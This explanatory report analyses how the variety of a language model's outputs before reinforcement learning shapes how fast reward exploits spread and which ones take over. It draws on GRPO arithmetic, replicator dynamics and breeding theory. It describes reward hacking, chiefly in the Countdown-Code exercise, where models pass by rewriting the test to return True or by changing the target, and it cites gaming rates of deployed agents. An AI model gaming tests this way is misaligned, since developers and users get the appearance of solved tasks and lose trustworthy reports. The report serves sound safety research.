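# How output diversity before reinforcement learning shapes which reward exploits are found

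## Reward exploits, preference tuning and the variety of a model's outputs

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it to improve language models at tasks such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can do the scoring. The score only approximates what the developer wants, so a model can learn to score well without doing the task, a failure researchers call reward hacking. What the model tended to write before RL may affect how soon this happens and which exploits it finds. Before RL, many language models go through preference tuning, a stage of training on human judgements that usually makes their outputs less varied.

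*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a coding exercise. The model receives a few numbers and a target, and has to write an arithmetic expression that uses each number exactly once and equals the target. One Python file states the puzzle and leaves a blank for the expression, and another contains the test that checks the answer. The model can edit both files, so it can pass the test by filling the blank correctly, by changing the target to a number it can reach, or by rewriting the test to return "True" for any expression.

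Khalifa and colleagues compute two scores for every attempt. RL trains the model on the proxy reward, which is 1 if the test passes and 0 otherwise. The true reward checks the expression against the original numbers and target, and the model never receives it. An attempt with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0 counts as reward hacking. In this report, a reward exploit is a kind of output that produces such attempts. Rewriting the test is one exploit, and changing the target is another.

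Most real tasks have no second score that is easy to obtain. Gui (2026) points out in *Coding or Cheating?* that in software repositories, passing the hidden tests only approximates a correct fix, and training reinforces whatever passes them, whether or not it is a real solution. Trained models differ widely in how often they take such shortcuts. In tests that the safety firm Gray Swan published in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). These rates describe models at the end of training, so they don't show when a habit appeared or what it developed from.

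### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over possible answers to a given prompt, which RL researchers call the policy. Whether a model "can" tamper with a test then depends on how much probability its policy gives to answers that do so.

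Each stage of training reshapes the policy. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on prompts paired with good answers, which teaches it to follow instructions. Preference tuning comes next because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to these comparisons. They then use RL to push the policy towards answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for straying far from the fine-tuned model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the compared pairs without a separate reward model.

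The reward model in RLHF is already a proxy, and Liu and colleagues warn that a policy can exploit its weaknesses. The exploits discussed here mostly arise later, during RL with verifiable rewards, where a program, an answer key or sometimes another language model is used to check whether an output passes.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook that Lambert still updates, describes how the order of these stages has changed. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe, follows the standard order: fine-tuning on about a million examples, preference tuning on about a million pairs, and then RL on about ten thousand prompts. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on reasoning samples before large-scale RL and used preference reward models only in the last stage. Several recent recipes train separate specialists, each with its own fine-tuning and RL, and merge them into one model at the end.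 So preference tuning does not always come before the main RL stage. But every recipe has a starting policy, the policy when RL begins, and the variety of its outputs depends on all the earlier training.

### One step of GRPO

Many of the relevant experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate the expected score, so that training can reward results that exceed it. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), GRPO drops that network, which is typically as large as the policy, and instead estimates the expected score from the scores of a group of answers.

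A step begins with the current policy writing several answers to the same prompt. The grader scores each one. The algorithm then converts every score into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token in an answer is assigned that answer's advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in answers with a negative advantage. Clipping limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy, and many versions add a KL term, which penalizes distance from a reference model.

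Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at a Countdown puzzle. Two solve it, one passes by rewriting the test, and five fail. The mean reward is 0.375, and the sample standard deviation is about 0.52. Each of the three passing attempts gets an advantage of +1.21, and each failure gets −0.72, so GRPO reinforces the tampering as strongly as a correct solution. On a harder puzzle, where seven attempts fail and only the tampering passes, its advantage rises to +2.47. In general, GRPO reinforces a passing attempt more strongly when fewer attempts in its group pass. In a group of eight, a passing attempt's advantage is √(7(1−q)/(8q)), where q is the share of the group that passes. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) uses this formula in a study of how policies exploit automated judges.

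If all eight attempts receive the same reward, whether they are all right, all wrong or all cheating, the formula divides zero by zero. Standard implementations then set every advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward-driven part of the objective is then zero for any setting of the model's parameters, so its gradient is also zero and only the KL penalty can still move the policy. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) checked this on 190 mathematics problems that a small model had either solved in all of 512 attempts or failed in all of them. During training on these problems, the advantage signal vanished and the KL penalty dominated the updates.

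The other limit concerns outputs that never appear in a group. Lyu and colleagues note that a pattern is reinforced only when the policy samples it and the judge rewards it. Before training an off-the-shelf instruction-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters, they sampled 174,760 of its answers and searched them for 14 known kinds of exploit, such as an answer consisting of a lone bracket. They found 19 instances. At that rate, with 256 answers per training step, an exploit would appear about once every 36 steps. An output that never appears receives no direct reward, but it can still become more likely, because all outputs depend on the same parameters and reinforcing one shifts others.

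### What counts as variety

"Diversity" can refer to several quantities here, and they need not move together.

Researchers most often report token entropy. At one position it equals −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible next token. It is zero when one token is certain and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely (with natural logarithms). *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) averages it over the positions in each answer, then over answers and prompts, to get the policy's entropy. Below, "entropy" alone means this average. Entropy doesn't show whether different tokens amount to a different approach. *DyJR* (2026) makes the same criticism and counts approaches instead. Before RL, on a database-query task with labelled reasoning styles, the model used at least five styles across 32 answers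 for about 80% of questions.

Diversity can be measured as entropy over whole answers, but Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Diversity* that wrong answers vastly outnumber right ones, so high entropy may mean only that the model is wrong in many ways. They propose counting only the answers that the verifier accepts. This helps when the verifier is sound, but in Countdown-Code, where a model can pass by rewriting the test, this method would count such answers as useful variety.

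Semantic entropy is closer to the ordinary meaning of "different answers". It puts two answers in the same class if each implies the other, adds up the probability of the answers in each class, and takes the entropy over classes. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025), which adapts the measure from earlier work by Kuhn and colleagues, notes that paraphrases and synonyms therefore do not raise it. Semantic entropy does not show whether answers differ in how the grader scores them, since ten distinct approaches may all fail or all pass.

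Token entropy is perhaps a reasonable stand-in for variety of meaning within a single training run, but using it to compare models is riskier. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) followed a 7-billion-parameter model through GRPO under four entropy settings and found an average rank correlation of 0.88 between entropy and the share of distinct five-token sequences in its answers, although that share measures wording rather than meaning. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) found that entropy and variety of meaning rise together, but that fine-tuning nearly tripled the increase in variety of meaning associated with a given increase in entropy. A tuned model with lower entropy than its untuned parent may therefore have lost less variety of meaning than the drop in entropy suggests.

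*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines reward variance, for one prompt, as the variance of the reward over answers drawn from the policy, or equivalently half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently drawn answers. It depends on both the policy and the grader, so the same reward model can separate one policy's answers well and give another policy's answers nearly equal scores. It differs from the reward model's accuracy, which depends only on whether the model ranks answers correctly, not on how far apart their scores are. For a pass-or-fail reward with pass rate p, the variance is p(1−p), which peaks at one half, where *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) also finds GRPO's learning signal strongest. Reward variance does not distinguish between different ways of passing.

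Propensity is the probability that the starting policy produces a given exploit. Researchers estimate it by sampling many answers and counting how many contain the exploit. Propensity doesn't measure whether the grader will accept the exploit, so Lyu and colleagues multiply it by the grader's acceptance rate. They scale the product up to the number of answers in a training step and call the result the exploit's exposure. A test rewritten to return "True" always passes, so that exploit's acceptance rate is 1, and its exposure for a fixed number of answers depends only on its propensity.

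Two hypothetical policies show how loosely these quantities can be related. Policy A words its reasoning in hundreds of ways, solves 10% of Countdown puzzles and never tampers with the test. Policy B writes nearly the same text every time, solves 8% and rewrites the test in another 2%. Both pass 10% of the time, so if those rates hold on every puzzle, both have a reward variance of 0.09. A has much higher entropy, but it gives RL no tampering to reinforce, while about one in seven of B's groups of eight attempts contains at least one case.

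### Speed and direction

The variety left in the starting policy could affect both the speed and the direction of later reward hacking. Speed is how many training steps pass before an exploit becomes common, and the step at which its frequency crosses a stated threshold is its onset. Direction is which of the available exploits takes over, and it can differ even within one small environment. In the runs of Khalifa and colleagues, a 3-billion-parameter model that went straight into RL ended up moving the target, while a 7-billion-parameter model that first trained on another model's solutions, a few of which cheated, ended up rewriting the test. The two models differ in size as well as training history, so this contrast alone cannot show that the starting policy determined which exploit took over.

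Plant and animal breeders have long worked on a similar problem. A breeder who keeps only the heaviest hens will get a heavier flock if the hens differ in weight and their offspring inherit part of that difference. If every hen weighs the same, selection has no effect, just as a GRPO group with equal rewards gives the policy nothing to learn from. Breeding theory gives quantitative predictions of how far a population will shift in a generation and which other traits will change along with the selected one. The variety must be in the trait under selection, so a flock with every colour of plumage but a uniform weight will not respond to selection for weight. By the same reasoning, a policy could lose much of its variety in tone and phrasing without becoming any slower to find an exploit.

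The comparison with selective breeding is inexact. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies small or rare differences in reward in a way that a breeder's choice of parents does not. A policy also has no separate individuals, so an update that reinforces one answer can change the probability of answers that no group contained.

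## Why reward variance sets the speed of learning

Breeders predict the result of one round of selection with a formula they call the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

The selection differential, S, is how far the average of the chosen parents exceeds the average of the whole flock. The response, R, is how far the next generation's average exceeds the present generation's. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences parents pass on to their offspring. If a flock averages 2.0 kg, the chosen parents average 2.4 kg and heritability is 0.3, the next generation should average 2.0 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 2.12 kg.

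Variation enters through S, which is zero in a flock of uniform weight, whatever the heritability.

### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

The population geneticist George Price published a more general formula in the early 1970s. Divide a population into types, and let z be the value of some trait in each type. Let w be the type's relative fitness, the factor by which its share of the population grows in one generation. The change in the average trait is then

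Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The covariance term is the change that comes from some types becoming more common than others. The other term covers changes in the types themselves, as when chicks differ from their parents. For a breeder selecting heavy birds, the covariance term is the selection differential S, which is how much the parents' average weight exceeds the flock's. Chicks usually inherit only a fraction h² of that difference, so the other term is −(1 − h²)S and the total change is h²S, the breeder's equation.

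*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) rewrites the covariance as a slope multiplied by a variance. If β is the slope of a regression of fitness (w) on the trait (z), then Cov(w, z) = β × Var(z). For a given strength of selection (β), doubling the trait's variance doubles the selection differential.

When the trait is fitness itself, the slope is 1, so selection raises mean fitness by exactly the variance in fitness. This is Fisher's theorem, which *The Price equation program* (2018) derives algebraically. Ronald Fisher stated it in 1930 for genetic variance and considered it exact, yet mean fitness in real populations often fails to rise. *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (2015) credits Price with explaining why: Fisher had split the total change into two parts, and the theorem covers only the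 part due to selection. The other part can be just as large, as *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) shows with the extreme case of fitness measured relative to the population's average. Mean fitness is then always 1, so environmental change must cancel the whole gain from selection.

### Mean reward and its variance

A policy can stand in for the population, with outputs as the types and their probabilities as the shares. If the grader is fixed, an output earns the same reward throughout training, so the term for changes in the types is zero. What remains is to specify how the probabilities grow. The simplest rule makes each output grow in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the policy's average:

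dπ(a)/dt = π(a) × [r(a) − r̄]

Here π(a) is the probability of output a, r(a) is its reward and r̄ is the mean reward. Evolutionary game theorists call this the replicator equation. To get the change in mean reward, multiply both sides by r(a) and add up over all outputs:

dr̄/dt = Σ π(a) r(a)² − r̄² = Var(r)

So under this rule, mean reward rises at a rate equal to the reward variance. Entropy does not appear in the result. A policy split evenly between two wordings of the same correct answer has 1 bit of entropy (0.69 nats) but zero reward variance, so it learns nothing. A policy split evenly between a success and a failure has the same entropy but a reward variance of 0.25.

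Reward variance also differs from an exploit's propensity, though the two are nearly equal when the exploit is the only output that passes and its probability p is small. The variance is then p(1 − p), or roughly p. If honest solutions pass too, the variance can be large even when the exploit is rare. Mean reward then rises quickly, but the replicator rule multiplies the probabilities of the exploit and the honest solutions by the same factor, so the exploit's share of passing outputs doesn't change.

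### How gradient training departs from the replicator rule

Developers train language models with policy gradients, not the replicator rule. Policy gradients change the model's parameters and, through them, its logits, the raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. Theorists often simplify this by giving each output its own adjustable logit. The gradient then changes the logit of output a at the rate π(a)[r(a) − r̄]. Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024), in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is the replicator expression, applied to logits instead of probabilities.

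The difference matters most for rare outputs. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, write out the effect on probabilities, with A(a) short for r(a) − r̄:

dπ(a)/dt = π(a) × [π(a)A(a) − Σ π(b)²A(b)]

The sum runs over all outputs b and is the same for every a. Each output's advantage inside the bracket is now also multiplied by that output's probability. Two outputs with equal rewards grow by the same percentage under the replicator rule even if one is ten times as common, whereas the softmax gradient pushes the common one ten times as strongly.

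Hennes and colleagues show the consequence in a game where a player earns a point for matching an opponent's choice of heads or tails. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails from then on. By the time of the switch, a softmax learner has made tails very unlikely and is slow to make it likely again, whereas a learner that follows a discrete version of the replicator rule adapts quickly. The example has no sampling noise, so the slowness comes from the update rule alone.

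When the learner works from samples, replicator-style updates have higher variance than softmax gradient updates. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) explain in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* that each sampled replicator update must be divided by the probability of the sampled action, to make up for how rarely that action appears. In the softmax gradient, this division cancels out.

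Some algorithms come closer to the replicator rule than others. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) recovers it exactly by using the natural gradient, which measures step size by the change in the policy rather than in the parameters. In *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) find a close connection between the rule and an idealized form of PPO, in which every step finds the best policy under a penalty for moving away from the current one. Real PPO and GRPO runs only take gradient steps towards such an optimum, so the replicator rule probably overestimates how fast they amplify something rare.

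GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation makes up for part of the slowness. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the update is a direction, pointing from the failing answers towards the passing ones, multiplied by a size. When k of a group's G answers pass, the size is the standard deviation of the rewards, √(k(G − k))/G. Without the division, it would be the variance. In a group of eight, a single pass gives a standard deviation of 0.33 and a variance of 0.11, against 0.5 and 0.25 for an even split. The division therefore raises the distance a single pass moves the policy from 44% to 66% of the distance an even split does.

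Normalization changes how fast the policy improves from each starting point, but not what it is learning to do on a given prompt. According to *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), GRPO maximizes a rescaled version of the probability of success that always increases when that probability does.

### How long a rare exploit takes to reach 50%

Suppose an exploit earns a reward of 1, everything else the policy does earns 0, and a single logit controls the exploit's probability p. The reward variance is then v = p(1 − p). Under the replicator rule, p grows at the rate v, and under the plain softmax gradient it grows at v². For normalized training with very large groups, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive a rate of v^1.5 in *Rate or Fate?*. Their equation tracks the share of unrewarded answers, 1 − p, which shrinks as fast as p grows.

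Adding up the time spent at each value of p gives the total time from a starting probability p₀ to one half:

- Replicator: ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)
- Normalized gradient, very large groups: 2(1 − 2p₀)/√(p₀(1 − p₀))
- Plain softmax gradient: 1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)

The table compares a start at 1% with one at 0.1%. It also has a row for normalized training in groups of eight, calculated by numerically integrating Bay and Yearick's exact formula.

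| Update rule | Time from 1% | Time from 0.1% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | 4.6 | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| Normalized gradient, very large groups | 20 | 63 | 3.2 |
| Normalized gradient, groups of eight | 44 | 387 | 8.9 |
| Plain softmax gradient | 108 | 1,013 | 9.4 |

Units of time differ between the rules, so only ratios of times can be compared. If preference tuning made an exploit ten times rarer, the exploit would need about 50% longer to take over under the replicator rule and more than nine times as long under the plain gradient. How much the starting policy affects speed therefore also depends on the training algorithm.

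Groups of eight behave almost like the plain gradient because a small group rarely contains a rare exploit. In Bay and Yearick's formula for the average update, groups with exactly one success contribute p(1 − p)^(G−1) × √(G − 1). When p is far below 1/G, almost every group that contains a success contains only one, so the average push on the logit is about p√(G − 1), compared with about p for the plain gradient. Because the two differ only by a constant factor, the time to take over is again proportional to 1/p₀. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) proves that, at any pass rate, the average normalized update is between 2(G − 1)/G and √(G − 1) times the plain gradient, or between 1.75 and 2.65 times for groups of eight.

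A developer would need very large groups to get the milder, square-root dependence on propensity. Bay and Yearick calculate that a prompt with a 5% success rate needs groups of 69 to reach 95% of the large-group update. Their approximate formula gives about 2,500 for a 0.1% success rate, though they note that it underestimates the size needed at such low rates. They tested their equations by simulating GRPO on 6,000 artificial prompts, each with one adjustable logit. GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest prompts, while training without the division stalled. This supports the arithmetic, but a simulation with separate logits can't show how a language model would behave.

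The curves in these calculations are averages. In an individual run, early training on a rare exploit is mostly waiting for the exploit to appear in a sample. At a propensity of 0.1% and 256 samples per step, a step has about a 23% chance (1 − 0.999^256) of containing the exploit at least once. The average wait is a little over four steps, and about one run in twenty would go twelve steps without an instance. At a propensity of 1%, 92% of steps contain the exploit. The average update already includes the empty steps, so this waiting adds no further delay to the gradient rows of the table, but it does make the times of individual runs vary more.

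Even a behaviour much more common than a 0.1% exploit often produces groups whose answers all get the same reward. *Where Groups Split* (2026) gives the probability of such a group as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the success rate and G is the group size. With groups of eight, that is 66% for a success rate of 5% and 99.2% for the 0.1% exploit. When the exploit does turn up, it is usually alone in its group, so the group's whole estimate of what success looks like rests on a single answer. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that such updates have the worst signal-to-noise ratio. The update may then reinforce incidental features of that answer along with the exploit.

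If the grader accepts the exploit only a fraction c of the time, the same equations give a takeover time for a rare exploit that is roughly proportional to 1/(c × p₀) under the plain gradient or with small groups, and to 1/√(c × p₀) with very large groups. The product c × p₀ is the exploit's exposure for a single answer. So an exploit that the policy produces 1% of the time and the grader accepts a tenth of the time should take over about as quickly as one that the policy produces 0.1% of the time and the grader always accepts.

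Rad and colleagues tested their model by training a 3-billion-parameter language model to write Python with a deliberately unreliable grader. As predicted, accuracy improved when the grader passed correct programs more often than wrong ones and fell when it did the reverse. This is good evidence about the direction of learning, but weaker evidence for the growth curve used here, which also assumes that no other behaviour earns reward and that no KL penalty restrains the policy.

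### Reward variance in experiments

Razin and colleagues prove that low reward variance slows training for policies that write one token at a time with a neural network, as language models do. They assume exact gradients and very small steps, and ask how long it takes for the expected reward on a prompt to rise by an amount γ. Their bound is

time ≥ C / (8L²J²) × V^(−1/3)

V is the variance of the proxy reward under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. L is the maximum output length, and J is the greatest sensitivity of the model's logits to its parameters during that time. C is the smaller of 1 − e^(−γ/9) and 1 − e^(−7/(3λ)), where λ is the weight of the KL penalty. With no penalty, the second expression equals 1. The bound applies to a rise in either the proxy reward or the true reward.

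This is a minimum time, so low variance guarantees slow learning, but learning can be slow even when variance is high. The bound is also loose. If the variance falls tenfold, the bound rises by a factor of only 2.2, whereas the plain gradient in the two-behaviour case takes about nine times as long. Razin and colleagues prove that a policy with a separate logit for each output can learn one good output in a time of order 1/p₀, where p₀ is that output's starting probability, if the reward model scores it well above all others. The time depends on p₀ in the same way in the plain-gradient calculation.

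Their main experiment varied the reward model and kept the starting policy fixed, using a fine-tuned model with 2.8 billion parameters. A strong existing reward model served as the true reward. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of data and made a sixth by compressing the true scores, so that it ranked every pair of outputs correctly but gave them similar scores. With all the rewards on a common scale, the starting reward variance ranged from 0.63 for one of the trained proxies to 0.11 for the compressed one. They then trained the policy with RLOO, which subtracts an average reward, as GRPO does, but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

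After one pass through the data, the starting reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the rise in the true reward. The perfectly accurate reward model with squeezed scores raised the true reward much more slowly than the trained proxies did, even though the proxies ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own output pairs correctly. In the first couple of passes, training on a proxy worked better than training on the true reward, because the true reward had a variance of only 0.26.

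High variance in a proxy reward speeds up learning of whatever the proxy rewards, including behaviour it rewards by mistake. Razin and colleagues found that, with longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and could start to fall. In another experiment, with several starting policies and publicly available reward models, one inaccurate reward model had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest gains in proxy reward but not in true reward.

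These results strongly support reward variance as a predictor of learning speed, but the correlations come from only a handful of reward functions, one of which the researchers designed to be ineffective for training. None of the experiments changed only the diversity of a single model's outputs before RL, which would be necessary to isolate the effect of preference tuning.

### How far the comparison with selection goes

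Frank makes the broadest case for treating learning and natural selection as one kind of process. Starting from the Price equation, he writes any update to a set of parameters as

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The force f is the slope of performance with respect to the parameters. The matrix M rescales that slope, b covers other systematic changes such as momentum, and ξ is noise. In a population, M is the covariance matrix of the traits, so Mf is slope times variance for several traits. In Newton's method, M is the inverse of the curvature. Ordinary gradient descent rescales the slope equally in all directions, and the Adam optimizer, which is often used to train neural networks, adds momentum and its own rescaling.

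Frank says explicitly that this is a way of dividing up change, not an empirical hypothesis, so the shared form can't establish that reward variance predicts how fast a language model learns. The Price equation can't establish this either, because it holds for any change to a policy. For example, the change in average output length is always exactly Cov(w, length), where w is the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one. This becomes a prediction only if we assume that w follows reward, as the replicator rule does.

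Shared parameters can break that assumption. Before training a 0.6-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, Lin, Fang and Yan (2026), in *Steepest Paths First*, measured how length and reward were related among its answers to the same problem. Longer answers earned slightly less on average (covariance −0.0042), so replicator growth would make the answers shorter. But within ten steps of GRPO, the average length rose from 585 tokens to 964.

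Lin and colleagues account for this with a modified selection equation, which splits the covariance by direction in parameter space and weights each part by how strongly a small move in that direction changes the policy. A few directions had far more influence than the rest, and along the most influential one, longer answers went with higher reward. The weighted equation gave the correct direction of early length change in all three settings they tried, including one where answers got shorter. However, the equation describes idealized training, and when they replayed the first real GRPO step, that step slightly shortened answers on net. Answers grew longer only as consistent pushes toward length accumulated over later steps.

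The same equation, applied to reward instead of length, implies that reward variance alone does not determine the speed of learning either. Differences in reward speed up learning more when they lie along directions in which the model changes easily, so two starting policies with equal reward variance could learn at different rates.

The share of a policy's variation that training can use resembles heritability (h²), which determines how much of the variation selection can use. But breeders estimate heritability from the resemblance between relatives, and a policy has no parents or offspring to compare. In the simplified policy with one logit per output, an answer is identical whenever it recurs, which would correspond to a heritability of 1. In a neural network, the usable share depends on the parameters, the prompt and the optimizer, and it changes during training, so no single number measured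 beforehand can serve the purpose that h² serves in breeding.

Training can also produce behaviour that was practically absent at the start. Mutation plays this role in biology, and it weakens Fisher's result. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) shows that mean fitness is certain to rise only when mutation rates are very low. The model of Rad and colleagues has no mutation, so a behaviour that starts with a probability of exactly zero stays there. A language model's softmax, however, gives every possible token a nonzero probability, and shared parameters can make even unsampled answers more likely. The times in the table leave out this effect, so they may be too long for an exploit that starts out extremely rare.

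## Why learning follows the directions in which outputs already vary

A policy can raise its average reward in many ways, such as writing longer answers, getting more answers right or tampering with more tests. Reward variance alone doesn't determine which of these will happen. Breeders face the same problem when they select for several traits at once. The breeder's equation shows that a population can change most in the trait that varies most, even when selection favours another trait more strongly.

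### The Lande equation

With several traits, the breeder's equation becomes the Lande equation:

Δz̄ = Gβ

Watanabe (2023), in *Exact expressions and numerical evaluation of average evolvability measures*, defines the terms. Δz̄ lists the change in each trait's average over one generation. The selection gradient, β, lists how much relative fitness rises with each trait when the other traits stay the same. G is a matrix with the genetic variance of each trait on its diagonal. Its other entries are genetic covariances, which measure how much two traits vary together genetically, as when the same genes make a bird both heavier and longer-winged.

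Suppose two traits have genetic variances of 4 and 0.25 and no covariance, and the selection gradient is (0.5, 1). The first trait changes by 4 × 0.5 = 2, and the second by 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. The first trait changes eight times as much as the second, even though selection on it is half as strong. On a graph with one trait on each axis, the population moves at an angle of 56° to the direction of selection.

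Covariance between the two traits can also make a trait change in the opposite direction to the one selection favours, or change when selection doesn't act on it. If the covariance is −0.8, the first trait rises by 1.2 and the second falls by 0.15, although selection favours an increase in both. If the covariance is +0.8 and the selection gradient is (0.5, 0), so that selection acts only on the first trait, the second still rises by 0.4.

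### Lines of least resistance

The biologists Thomas Hansen and David Houle proposed a measure of how well a population can respond to a particular kind of selection. They call it evolvability:

e(β) = βᵀGβ / βᵀβ

Evolvability is the genetic variance in the direction of selection. It equals the distance the population moves in that direction per unit of selection strength. In the example without covariance, it is (0.5 × 2 + 1 × 0.25) / (0.5² + 1²) = 1. The average over all possible directions is 2.125, so this population responds less than half as much to the selection it faces as it would, on average, to selection in a random direction. A stricter version, conditional evolvability, assumes that selection also prevents any change in other directions, and is only 0.31 in this example.

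Populations can evolve most readily along the axis with the most genetic variance, which Dolph Schluter called the genetic line of least resistance. *Population Divergence along a Genetic Line of Least Resistance* (Costa e Silva, Potts and Harrison, 2020) traces the idea to his work on stickleback fish. Schluter suggested that when populations start to diverge, they tend to evolve close to this axis, even when another direction would improve fitness faster.

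Long-term studies of birds provide good evidence that the effect matters in the wild. Teplitsky, Tarka and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing Multivariate Constraints to Evolution across Ten Long-Term Avian Studies*, analysed wing, leg and bill length and body mass in ten populations of seven species. One axis, roughly overall body size, accounted for about 61% of the genetic variance, and selection was nearly at right angles to it. Evolvability in the direction of selection was 1.7 times lower than in random directions. Genetic correlations reduced the predicted rate of adaptation by 28% on average, though the reduction was statistically significant in only four populations. In collared flycatchers, for instance, selection favoured longer wings and lower mass, but the two traits had a positive genetic covariance. Both traits were predicted to respond when the covariance was ignored, but only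 mass was predicted to respond significantly when it was included.

Red deer on the Scottish island of Rum seem much less constrained. Walling, Morrissey and colleagues studied survival to breeding age, age at first breeding, lifespan and yearly breeding success in *A Multivariate Analysis of Genetic Constraints to Life History Evolution* (2014). The predicted response was 17.6° away from the direction of selection in females and 52.2° away in males, with wide margins of error. Most of the deflection in males came from unequal variances. The covariances raised male evolvability by a factor of 2.4 because they were all positive and selection favoured higher values of every trait.

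The bird and deer studies calculated responses from the Lande equation but did not check them against later evolution. Costa e Silva and colleagues instead studied past divergence in four wood properties of *Eucalyptus globulus*. Across ten populations, the main axis of divergence lay only 5.9° from the main axis of genetic variation. Evolvability averaged 1.287% along the directions in which populations had diverged, against 0.452% along random directions. However, they point out that past selection may have shaped G, so the alignment doesn't prove that G steered evolution. *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution* compares divergence with genetic variation in the ancestral population, which later selection could not have shaped, and also finds that the two are closely aligned.

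### The covariance rule for a policy

A similar equation holds for a policy. Let q(a) be any fixed property of output a, such as its length or whether it contains a certain word. Multiplying both sides of the replicator equation by q(a) and adding up over all outputs gives

dq̄/dt = Σ π(a) q(a) r(a) − q̄ r̄ = Cov(q, r)

So the average of any property q changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy reward. If q is the reward itself, that rate is the reward's variance. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so the relevant covariance is within those answers, not across prompts.

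To account for several properties, we can regress the reward on all of them at once. The regression slopes replace β, and the covariance matrix of the properties among the policy's outputs replaces G. The earlier example could describe a policy whose answers vary greatly in length but little in accuracy, trained by a grader that rewards accuracy twice as strongly as length. Training would at first mostly make the answers longer. If preference tuning had reduced the variance in length from 4 to 0.25, length would change by only 0.125, while accuracy would still change by 0.25. A loss of variety can therefore change what a policy learns as well as how fast it learns. Shared parameters can override these covariances, as they did with answer length in the experiments of Lin and colleagues.

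### When true quality rises and falls

If q is the true reward, the covariance rule implies that its average rises while its covariance with the proxy reward is positive and falls once that covariance is negative.

Suppose a grader gives failed attempts 0, honest solutions 0.8 and an exploit 1. The starting policy fails 88% of the time, solves the task honestly 10% of the time and uses the exploit 2% of the time. Under the replicator rule, the share of honest solutions grows as long as the average reward is below 0.8. It peaks at 59%, when the exploit has reached 33%, and then declines towards zero. If the exploit starts at 0.2% instead, with failures making up the difference, honest solutions reach 90% before they decline. Honest solutions increase for longer when the exploit starts out rarer, but in this model the exploit still eventually replaces them. If the grader gives honest solutions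 1 as well, the covariance never turns negative, and the policy ends up with 83% honest solutions and 17% exploits, the same ratio as at the start.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove a closely related result for choosing among a model's outputs without training it. The method they analyse generates several answers and picks one at random, giving higher-scoring answers exponentially better odds. As this preference for high scores strengthens, the true reward peaks where its covariance with the proxy score's percentile reaches zero. For a broad class of selection methods, they show that the true reward either rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction once.

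They also built a proxy that matched the true reward except among its highest-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. Even when the mismatch affected only the top 5% of answers, always choosing the highest-scoring of about 50 lost a noticeable amount of true reward. Milder, well-tuned selection earned 10% more. A proxy can therefore look reliable on nearly all of the starting policy's outputs and still fail on those that selection favours most.

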